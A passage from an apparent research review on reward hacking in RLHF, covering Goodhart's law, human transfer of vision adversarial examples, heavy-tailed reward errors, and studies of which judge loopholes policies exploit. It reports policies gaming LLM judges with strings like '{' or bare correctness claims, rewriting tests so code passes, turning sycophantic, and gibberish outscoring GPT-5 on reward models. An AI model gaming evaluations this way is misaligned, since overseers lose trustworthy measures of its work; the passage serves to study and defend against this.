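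Gleave and colleagues cite their work on KataGo, a Go program, as evidence that strong systems remain exploitable. They trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. This is good evidence that a system with excellent average performance can still have large weaknesses, but weaker evidence about what RLHF will do, because the adversary could gain only by beating KataGo, while a policy can also raise its reward by writing better answers. Training favours an exploit when it is easier to reach than an equally rewarding improvement. Exploits were probably easier to reach in the experiments of Tiwari and colleagues, since the small policy could solve almost none of the competition problems. On tasks that the policy can learn to do well, the pressure towards exploits may be much lower.

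Tamber and colleagues likewise describe the policy as an adaptive adversary of the reward model, and their results give this description some practical support. They trained reward models to resist several kinds of attack at once, including character edits, token swaps and inserted sentences. RLHF with these models produced less reward hacking and better-aligned policies, so a defence built against hostile edits also helped against a policy that had not been instructed to attack.

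However, this is a direct attack, in which the policy is the attacker and the reward model is the victim. In a substitute-model attack, the attacker fools the substitute in order to fool a different target. Gleave and colleagues do warn that the main system may "simply learn to trick the human", and they suggest that people may have adversarial examples which are hard to find because experiments on people are expensive. Both are conjectures about transfer, and they could be false even if a reward model is very easy to exploit.

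The *Open Problems* survey treats the raters' error and the reward model's error as separate problems. It sorts the failures of RLHF by the step where they arise: collecting human feedback, training the reward model or training the policy. The feedback problems include the danger that people can be misled and that a policy can therefore game their evaluations. The reward model problems include the danger that a model will generalise badly even from correct labels. The survey calls both fundamental, meaning that a full solution would have to go beyond RLHF.

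The division is useful for deciding what to change, since more accurate labels will not fix a reward model that generalises badly. The survey cites a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. This shows that people miss errors, but not whether training steers a policy towards the errors they miss. The two types of failure can also be hard to tell apart from the policy's behaviour. For example, a policy may invent citations because raters approve of them or because the reward model alone overvalues them, and one has to ask the raters to find out which.

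Some researchers think a fragile reward model matters little as long as the final policy is good, because developers release the policy and can throw the reward model away. If the policy finds an exploit between two rounds of labelling, raters will see it in the next round and prefer something else, and the refitted reward model will stop rewarding it. On this view, the reward model only has to be roughly right about what the current policy is likely to write, not withstand every possible attack. Its weaknesses mean that developers need more labels.

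This is a strong argument about reward-model artifacts, and the practical success of RLHF supports it, but it depends on the raters noticing the exploit. If an output fools them too, the new labels repeat the mistake and the next reward model learns it again. The raters' fragility then matters a great deal, even if the reward model's matters little. Raters who approved the exploit during training will probably also approve it when they assess the final policy.

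Even artifacts could take many labels to correct if each correction stops only one trick. Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, although combining several kinds worked better. A temporary exploit might also change the policy in other ways. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a "Hacker" policy to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model. A Hacker that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter or agree with the user), though its training had not rewarded that. Normal RLHF does not train a policy specifically to find weaknesses, so the side effect may be smaller there.

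### The same events as Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes over-optimisation without an attacker or a victim. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In RLHF, the reward model's score is a measure of quality, and training makes it the target.

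How much damage this does depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple case:

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero. Then the expected goal for an output that scores m is

E[G | M = m] = m · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ξ²)

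where σ_G² and σ_ξ² are the variances of the goal and the error. If the variances are equal, half of every extra point of score is real. Selecting for high scores gives less than it promises, but it still helps. The paper calls this a very weak Goodhart's law. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are less rare than huge successes, the relation reverses at the top, and among the highest scores a higher score goes with lower quality.

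More optimisation can make the chosen output worse, as a made-up example shows. Suppose true quality varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the score equals the quality, except that one output in a thousand contains a glitch that adds 100 points. A set of 100 outputs usually contains no glitch, and its highest-scoring output is on average about 23 points better than a typical one. A set of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one glitch, in which case an output with a glitch wins whatever its quality. The average advantage across all sets of 1,000 is therefore only about 14 points.

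David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting on it also selects for error. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outside the range where the correlation held, as with the unpunctuated answer, for which the reward model had hardly any data. In causal Goodhart, the measure tracks a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length: informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure.

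A substitute-model attack belongs to the adversarial type, which Gao and colleagues reserve for a policy that "actively manipulates the proxy". They did not expect this in their experiments because they thought their 2022 models were too weak, and they warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones. Tamber and colleagues call any policy in RLHF an adversary, whether or not it pursues a strategy. The two groups disagree partly about words, since both expect training to find flaws in the reward model. But a policy that understood how it was being judged could look for weaknesses in raters that no reward model had captured, while ordinary training can find only weaknesses that affect the reward.

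Goodhart's law is a simpler description of most RLHF. It requires no intent and no original input to modify, and it allows for real improvement along the way. It is less helpful about people, because RLHF has two measures, the reward model's score and the raters' approval, and training optimizes approval only through the score. Wen and colleagues apply the law to approval as well, which becomes a less accurate guide to quality once it is the target. But the law does not predict how often outputs that fool the reward model also fool raters. Research on attacks measures this as the transfer rate. Measuring it for people means searching for inputs that fool a model and then showing them to human judges.

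## Have attacks built on a model ever fooled people?

Vision researchers have found that image attacks computed on neural networks influence what people report seeing. The effect ranges from barely measurable to very large, and it is not always clear that the people were mistaken.

### Brief exposure

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed each change to an image using ten classifiers together, to make it more likely to fool people too. Their main test used only pictures that all ten classifiers got wrong. They also added a layer that imitates the eye by blurring the image more at points further from the centre of gaze. This stopped the changes from relying on fine detail that a viewer could not see.

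The 38 participants classified pictures as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small additional influence changes the error rate. The attack changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. Viewers could notice the changes, but with enough time they generally still recognised the original object.

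Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers needed controls. In one, they flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The amount of noise stayed the same, but the flipped pattern fooled two test networks at most 1.5% of the time, compared with 57% to 89% for the real attack. In another, viewers had to answer "cat" or "dog" when the picture showed something unrelated, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog".

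People chose the attack's target class more often than chance in all three groups of pictures. They also made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on those with the upside-down pattern. This was true of 22 of 35 participants for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables.

### Unlimited time

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe a brief-exposure experiment with the same design and the same number of participants in each group. They estimate that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. But when other participants sorted the cats and dogs without a time limit, they still got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong, against 8.9% of the controls. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from changes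 that covered up informative parts of the picture.

Their next three experiments, with nearly 400 participants each, avoided this problem. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked, and the changes were much smaller, between 2 and 16 brightness levels. Both pictures might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants picked the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always chose the sharper picture would give the same answer to both questions, so a preference for sharpness could not produce the result.

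Participants tended to choose the version the attack predicted. With changes of only 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used in the search chose it 85.3% of the time.

This influence is real but weak. Participants made few errors when they classified the altered pictures one at a time, even with changes of 16 levels. The attack swayed them only when the picture's actual content did not determine the answer.

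### Attacks on robust networks

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found much stronger effects by using networks trained on adversarial examples as the substitute. This training was the defence that had protected a target in the MetaMind study. To fool such a network, an attacker usually has to add something that looks like the other class, because the network has learned to ignore many changes that mean nothing to people.

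Participants recruited online saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. The researchers limited the total change to each picture to a distance of 30, on a scale where two ordinary photographs from the same collection are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of this size does not stop people from recognising an object, and changes computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. With changes computed on a robust network, participants chose an animal other than the original about 90% of the time.

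The researchers could also choose which category people would mistake an image for. Participants picked the chosen category about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of that category, within the same limit, did not work. The disruption was much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on people seeing the image only briefly. People were still harder to fool than a second robust network of the same type, and needed changes about twice as large.

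### Did the attack fool people or change the picture?

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, think it "exceedingly unlikely" that proper adversarial examples for people exist. They use "proper" in the same sense as for machines, where a tiny change to any picture can make the viewer give any label chosen in advance. Changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range is enough to make a standard network call a picture of bananas a crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no such change would work on people, who rely heavily on an object's shape, which tiny changes cannot alter much.

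They accept that the patterns in the 2018 experiment were more than arbitrary noise to people. But they object that the experiment used similar classes, such as cats and dogs, under conditions in which people misjudged about a quarter of the pictures anyway. They also describe a test that would prove them wrong.

| Experiment | Size of change, as a share of the pixel range | Viewing time | Effect on people |
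|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Up to 12.5% | 63–71 ms | More errors between similar classes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | Up to 0.8% | Unlimited | 52% choose the predicted version of a pair |
| Gaziv and colleagues | About 7.7% if spread evenly | 200 ms | About 60% choose the target category |
| Test proposed by Wichmann and Geirhos | Up to 1% | At least 100–200 ms | People would have to call bananas a crocodile |

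None of the three passes the test. Gaziv and colleagues address the complaints about similar classes and very short exposure, but their changes are far above 1%. Veerabadran and colleagues stay below 1%, but their participants compared two versions of a picture and leaned one way by two percentage points. The conjecture therefore still stands, but it is narrow, and people can be open to influence without being as fragile as a standard network.

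Forced choices raise another doubt, because participants may guess what a picture is supposed to resemble without seeing it that way. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), participants could often anticipate which label a machine would give to an adversarial image, which is different from being fooled by it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. Agreement fell to near chance when these factors were controlled. This doubt is reasonable for the experiment where participants had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog. It is less convincing for the experiment with nine animals, because the correct answer was always on the list and most participants chose another.

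In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best robust network on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. They changed pixels by up to 8 of 255 levels, and 2,629 pictures fooled the network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled those pictures. The people's average accuracy was about 64%, well below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. On 39% of these, or roughly 280, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

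These figures are rough because there were only three raters, all from the research team, but they show that a small numerical change can make people confidently call a tiny, blurry picture by another name. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the original label is no longer correct. If an attack changes a picture of a horse so that everyone sees a dog, then "dog" is the right answer, even though the picture originally showed a horse.

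The same doubt applies to the 90% disruption that Gaziv and colleagues measured. They count an answer as an error if it differs from the label of the original photograph, but some of their altered pictures may now depict another animal. Elsayed and colleagues had a clearer standard, because people with more time could usually see what the picture showed. They warned that anyone trying to fool viewers without a time limit would need a better way than human labels to establish the right answer. The experiments with the largest effects therefore give less clear evidence that people were wrong than the experiments with small effects.

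### Which conditions raised transfer to people

The best evidence concerns robust training, because Gaziv and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and the same limit on changes to the image. Networks trained against attacks of moderate size influenced people more efficiently than those trained against much smaller or much larger ones.

Even so, a robust network's labels can differ sharply from people's. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images that two of four robust classifiers would confidently label differently, such as a lion and a race car. They searched among the outputs of an image generator to keep the images reasonably natural. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels.

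The four classifiers each matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always disagreed and every choice matched exactly one of them. But if one had classified things as people do, the others would have scored lower and it could have scored about 86%, the rate at which the majority of other viewers predicted a participant's answer. Seventeen other robust classifiers not used in the search agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

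Reznik and colleagues explain that robust training constrains a network's behaviour only on images very close to natural pictures. This is compatible with the earlier successes, because a robust network still responds to images similarly enough to people for many attacks to transfer. But a search for images that the network and people judge differently will find plenty.

The type of network may also affect how much an attack influences people. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people attacks from two kinds of network side by side. People more often chose the attack computed on a self-attention network, which relates distant parts of an image directly, than the one computed on a convolutional network, which builds up from local patches. The self-attention attacks followed the edges of objects more closely. But when the researchers tested the two kinds separately, the rates were 52.5% and 51.5%,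 a difference that could be due to chance. Larger changes to the pixels reliably increased the influence.

There is weaker evidence that the 2018 attack benefited from its two special features, the use of several networks and a layer that imitates the eye. Elsayed and colleagues altered one picture of a cat to look like a dog, and the result looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks or removed the eye layer, but they did not test this on participants. A failed attack by Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks and humans*, is consistent with these features mattering. They used a single ordinary network and showed the pictures for 300 milliseconds, and their 14 participants judged the altered pictures as well as the originals. The test was not very sensitive, because participants only had to tell animate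 from inanimate things and the attack aimed to make the pictures look like a gibbon. Half the pictures showed faces, and a participant who saw a gibbon instead would still have correctly answered "animate".

None of these substitutes had been trained on answers from the people the attacks were meant to fool. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, trained networks on viewers' own answers, which made their method closer to the attack on MetaMind and to RLHF. They collected 116,715 judgments of ambiguous handwritten digits from 246 people. Fine-tuning on these judgments raised the networks' accuracy at predicting people's answers by about 20 percentage points, and adding an individual's own answers raised it by about 5 more.

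They then invited 18 new participants, collected about 500 answers from each and fitted a network to each person. They used the networks of two participants to generate digits that one should read as, say, a 3 and the other as a 7. The share of images on which the two split between the intended digits rose by only about 3 points from the earlier images, but when they did split, each person read the digit intended for them about 12 points more often. The digits had no correct reading, so the participants were steered rather than deceived. Still, the result suggests that a modest number of labels from a person can help an attacker predict which way that person will lean.

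### From pictures to text

The vision experiments show that a search on a model can move people's judgments in a direction chosen in advance, even if the search uses no human feedback. The experiments are weak evidence about how often this happens when raters judge text.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks respond to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. That might explain why both are sensitive to a faint texture or edge, but it gives no reason to expect the same invented citation to fool both a rater and a reward model. Text also has no equivalent of changing a pixel by two brightness levels, because a reader can see every altered word. The strings of gibberish that fool some LLM judges would look strange to a person.

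Other differences could make raters easier to fool than viewers. A viewer who looks longer at an altered picture of a spider can usually see the spider, because the evidence is in the picture, but a rater who rereads a false claim may find nothing wrong if the evidence against it is in a source they have not checked. A reward model has also learned from human choices about the same task the raters are doing, whereas most of the vision networks had learned only to name objects.

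## Which kinds of error does optimisation against a reward model favour?

In the vision experiments, researchers chose the mistake they wanted people to make, but in RLHF nobody chooses. Optimisation keeps whatever raises the reward model's score, whether that is better quality, a mistake that raters also make, or a mistake that only the reward model makes. Basic probability theory shows what determines the proportions of the three.

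### Splitting the score into three parts

Write the reward model's score for an output as

s = q + b + e

where q is true quality, b is the raters' own error and e is the reward model's error in predicting the raters. The raters' score is q + b. A shared exploit has a high b, a reward-model artifact has a high e, and an amplified preference has some of both. To keep the formulas short, measure each part as a difference from the policy's average output, so that all three have a mean of zero.

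Suppose the three parts are independent and follow normal distributions with variances σ_q², σ_b² and σ_e². The formula for Goodhart's law with a single error term then needs only one more variance in the denominator:

E[q | s] = s · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_b² + σ_e²)

Suppose the score s is the sum of independent, normally distributed parts, each with mean zero. The expected value of each part at a given score is then s times the part's covariance with s, divided by Var(s). Because the parts are independent, that covariance equals the part's own variance. Selecting outputs by score alone therefore raises each part's expected value in proportion to its variance.

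*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* shows that the version with one error term also holds approximately when the error is not normally distributed but stays within a narrow range. Its experiments used a large reward model in place of human raters, so nothing in them corresponds to b. The paper lists labellers' mistakes about what they want as a separate source of over-optimisation that its method does not capture.

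Suppose the variances are 1 for quality, 0.25 for the raters' error and 0.5 for the reward model's error. The score's variance is then 1.75, and its standard deviation is 1.32. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 picks an output with a score of about 3.32.

| Part of the score | Variance | Share of the gain | Average gain from best-of-100 |
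|---|---|---|---|
| True quality (q) | 1 | 57% | 1.90 |
| Raters' error (b) | 0.25 | 14% | 0.47 |
| Reward model's error (e) | 0.5 | 29% | 0.95 |

The chosen output is much better than average, but its score overstates the improvement by 1.42 points. Human raters would also mistakenly award 0.47 of those points, or about a third. The variances are invented, and a different task or group of raters would give a different fraction.

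Sampling more outputs increases the gains in quality, raters' error and model error, but does not change their shares of the total. Best-of-10 yields gains of 1.16 in quality, 0.29 in raters' error and 0.58 in model error, and best-of-10,000 yields 2.91, 0.73 and 1.46. A better reward model does change the shares. If its error variance fell from 0.5 to 0.1, best-of-100 would gain 2.16 in quality and only 0.22 in model error. The gain in raters' error would rise slightly, from 0.47 to 0.54, because selection would depend more on quality and raters' error.

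In this simple case, quality never falls, no matter how large n gets. But *Scaling Laws* found that quality fell under heavy optimisation, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for real reward models.

### When the parts are correlated

Without independence, each part rises in proportion to its covariance with the whole score. For the raters' error this is

Cov(b, s) = σ_b² + Cov(b, q) + Cov(b, e)

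Suppose the reward model tends to exaggerate whatever raters overrate, as with amplified preferences, and b and e have a correlation of 0.5. With the same variances as before, best-of-100 raises quality by 1.73, raters' error by 0.74 and model error by 1.17. Quality rises less than before and both errors rise more, and the share of the exploited score that transfers increases from 33% to 39%.

Correlation can also protect raters. If raters mostly overrate bad answers, b and q are negatively correlated, and the low quality of those answers keeps their scores down. When the correlation between b and q is −0.5 and e is independent of both, the covariance of b with the score is zero. Raters still make as many mistakes, but selecting for high scores no longer favours those mistakes.

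A more general result does not need normal distributions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take any measurable feature g of an output, such as whether it agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that best-of-n changes the average of g by

n · Cov(g, U^(n−1))

where U is the share of the policy's outputs that score no higher than the one in question. With n = 100, an output at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.37, while one at the 90th gets only 0.00003. Strong selection thus depends almost entirely on which features are common among the very highest scores. A feature may be slightly less common in good-scoring answers overall and still grow, if a few of the answers that have it score extremely well.

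The covariance depends on the policy's outputs as well as on the reward model. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested four reward models that consistently preferred answers without the keyword "AI". Best-of-n with these models still selected more answers containing the keyword, because the policy wrote better answers when it used it. The fact that a feature becomes more common under optimisation therefore does not show that either judge overrates it.

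### Rare but enormous errors

Huge errors are extremely unlikely when errors are normally distributed. If two independent normal parts each have a standard deviation of 1, a total of 10 is tens of billions of times more likely to consist of 5 and 5 than of 10 and 0, so a high score usually means that both parts are high. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so a very high total usually comes from one extreme part and one ordinary one.

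In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split a reward model's reward into true utility and an independent error, and keep only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average utility of the kept outputs falls back to the average for unselected outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the kept outputs grows without bound.

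The same proof applies to human approval if q + b replaces utility and e replaces the error. If e has by far the heaviest tail, very strong selection finds mostly artifacts, which are no better than the average output and which raters like no more than average. If b had the heaviest tail instead, the result would be worse for a developer, because approval would keep rising while quality returned to its starting level.

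There is some reason to expect e, rather than b, to have the longest tail. A scalar reward model can give any number to any string, but the log-odds it learns to predict have a practical ceiling. Suppose raters carelessly pick the answer they like less 1% of the time. Then an answer's log-odds of being preferred to a typical one cannot exceed log(99/1), or about 4.6, however good or persuasive it is. Any lead in score beyond that must be the reward model's own error. This argument is about an idealised reward model and is not a measurement.

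Kwa and colleagues checked their theorems by simulating best-of-n for n up to 65,536. They gave utility twice the standard deviation of the error, so most of the variation in reward among ordinary outputs came from utility. With normal errors, utility kept rising with n. With errors from a lognormal or Student's t distribution, both heavy-tailed, utility rose and then declined in all six combinations they tried. In five of the six, the decline began at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has an even heavier tail, utility never rose significantly.

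The KL penalty does not reliably prevent a policy from exploiting rare answers with very high scores. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an answer that scores 10,000. A policy that raises this chance to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to its average reward, and 99.9% of its answers are as before. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2 sampling. Kwa and colleagues prove that under a heavy-tailed reward there are always such policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily low divergence, but they do not prove that training will find them.

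To see whether it could, they trained a small language model with PPO and added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text but used "the" rather often. Later the reward passed a billion and the answers filled up with the word. They point out that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

It is less clear that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would practically never have written it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence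 of over 13 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, used a stronger search. They trained a policy to attack a newer reward model from the Skywork family by sending it tokens directly, without the prompt, which can produce high-scoring gibberish. The rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. A light tail among ordinary answers therefore does not guarantee a light tail among answers that an optimiser has searched for. However, the attack was more artificial than ordinary RLHF, and the second judge was not human.

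In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised the reward to powers of up to 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the answers, so best-of-n would choose the same ones. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of each reward, and as training continued under a KL penalty, the second reward model's score rose and then collapsed. A different penalty, which more strongly discourages making a few particular outputs much more likely, largely prevented the collapse.

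Quality can also fall when errors have light tails, if error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues believe that this dependence caused the falls in *Scaling Laws*. They give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers, because an overrated mediocre answer is far more common than an excellent answer with the same score.

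### What the policy can find

An error can earn reward only if the policy produces an output that contains it. The mathematics of a KL penalty gives a first estimate of how much this matters. Suppose a fraction p of the starting model's answers have some feature, and their average reward is higher than that of the other answers by an amount Δ. Under weak optimisation, Shapira and colleagues show, the feature's frequency rises by approximately

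p(1 − p) · Δ / β

where β is again the strength of the penalty. For a feature in 30% of answers, p(1 − p) is 0.21. For one in 0.1% of answers it is 0.001, so the same advantage in reward raises its frequency about 210 times less.

Strong optimisation can make an initially rare answer common if the reward model overrates it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a policy that writes two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a third answer 2% of the time. The reward, which mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature, ranks the two ordinary answers correctly but scores the rare one highest because of that feature. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The rare answer therefore becomes more likely than an ordinary one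 when its reward is higher by more than 3.2β. An answer with a starting probability of one in a million would need a lead of about 13β.

These formulas assume that training reaches the best possible policy. In practice, a policy has to produce an output before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether one can predict before training which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit first. Their policy was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on maths problems. The only reward came from an LLM judge that compared each answer with the correct one. These judges sometimes accept absurd answers, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The study covered 14 patterns of this kind.

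For each pattern they measured two rates in advance. One was how often the judge wrongly accepted it, which they tested on 471 problems. The other was how often the starting policy wrote it, which they estimated from 4,000 samples. From these they calculated the pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect in each training step of 256 answers:

exposure = 256 × (rate at which the policy writes it) × (rate at which the judge accepts it)

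In one 300-step run against a judge with known weaknesses, the patterns that exploit those weaknesses appeared in only 5 of 76,800 samples. The original policy almost never wrote these patterns, and it did not learn to use any of them during the run.

The researchers therefore had to plant the patterns to test exposure. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them. They rotated these rates across three versions of the policy, so the same flaw in the same judge was easier for some versions to find than for others.

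Of 36 main runs with seven judges, 12 led to exploitation. The first pattern the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. The researchers then recorded predictions for ten further runs. In four of these they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three. In the other six they planted just two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the two rates taken alone. Exposure was right all six times, and also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Two of the six runs show how the rates combine:

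| Run | Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes, from step 40 |
| A | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| B | Claim that the answer is correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, from step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure predicts only which exploit spreads first. In run A, "Thought process:" began to spread ten steps after "{" and had replaced it by step 300. GRPO compares answers within each group, so once most answers contain an accepted exploit, it favours a pattern that the judge accepts even more often, provided the policy still sometimes writes it.

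In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the policy rarely produced a correct answer that could be rewarded instead. GRPO scales each reward by how unusual it is within its group, so an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

In these experiments, Lyu and colleagues used one small policy, a list of known patterns and judges that check answers against a solution. They did not test reward models trained on human preferences. Their results are good evidence that a judge's flaws alone do not determine what training exploits, but the particular exposure needed may differ in ordinary RLHF.

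Evidence from coding tasks suggests that a policy's initial rate of cheating does not reliably predict how soon it will cheat in most of its answers. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes in the tests. Some policies that rarely cheated at first reached that point sooner than policies that started at a higher rate. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all affected the timing. More answers per problem led to earlier cheating, as one would expect if a policy has to find an exploit by chance.

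Earlier fine-tuning may also influence which exploit a policy learns. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could cheat on a number puzzle by rewriting the test so that it passed or by changing the target number to one they could reach. A model that had seen demonstrations of cheating before reinforcement learning always rewrote the test, while a model that had seen none changed the target. The two models also differed in size, so the demonstrations may not explain the whole difference.

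### Will human-like exploits come first?

A policy in RLHF starts from a language model trained mostly on human writing. Such a model often produces confident claims, flattery, padding and tidy lists, and almost never produces random strings. If training first exploits the reward model's errors on the outputs the policy produces most often, it should usually exploit errors on ordinary-looking text before errors on gibberish. Raters are also more likely to fall for a confident false claim than for a random string. The early exploits in RLHF should therefore fool people more often than a random sample of the reward model's flaws would.

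This is an inference from the results on exposure, and none of these studies tested it on human raters. Its weakest step is the assumption that text which reads like human writing will also fool humans. *Scaling Laws* lists the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which is right. With n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado, and with n = 30,000 one about a pothole. Every answer from n = 3 upwards was readable English, yet few people would prefer the tornado to the sponge. Similarly, Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy to promise a step-by-step solution, and that promise is a natural sentence that probably fools only a reward model.

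The advantage of starting from a human-like model may also fade during reinforcement learning. Best-of-n always samples from the starting model, so an output that appears 5 times in 76,800 samples has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 100 draws. Reinforcement learning samples from a policy that has already changed, and each change can make a previously rare output likely enough to be sampled. In the experiment with the word "the", the policy first produced reasonable text that used the word slightly too often, and from there reached its absurd final answers. If the inference is right, raters should approve of many exploits found early in training and reject more of the later ones.

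## Which high-scoring outputs fool only the reward model?

Some outputs get very high rewards even though no reader would mistake them for an answer. Researchers have found some of these outputs by searching for them and others by accident, when a training run collapsed.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They used GRPO to train a language model to raise the score, but scrambled its outputs with a fixed substitution before the reward model scored them. The training therefore explored text that an ordinary policy would almost never write. They tried two ways of scrambling and repeated the attack on a second Skywork model, built on Qwen instead of Llama. Each test used 100 prompts and eight outputs per prompt.

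| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Beats GPT-5's answer | Average score, Qwen-based model | Beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, first scrambling | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second scrambling | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained generator produced programming terms, stray punctuation and fragments of several languages, which scored +43.75, compared with +30.63 for GPT-5's story.

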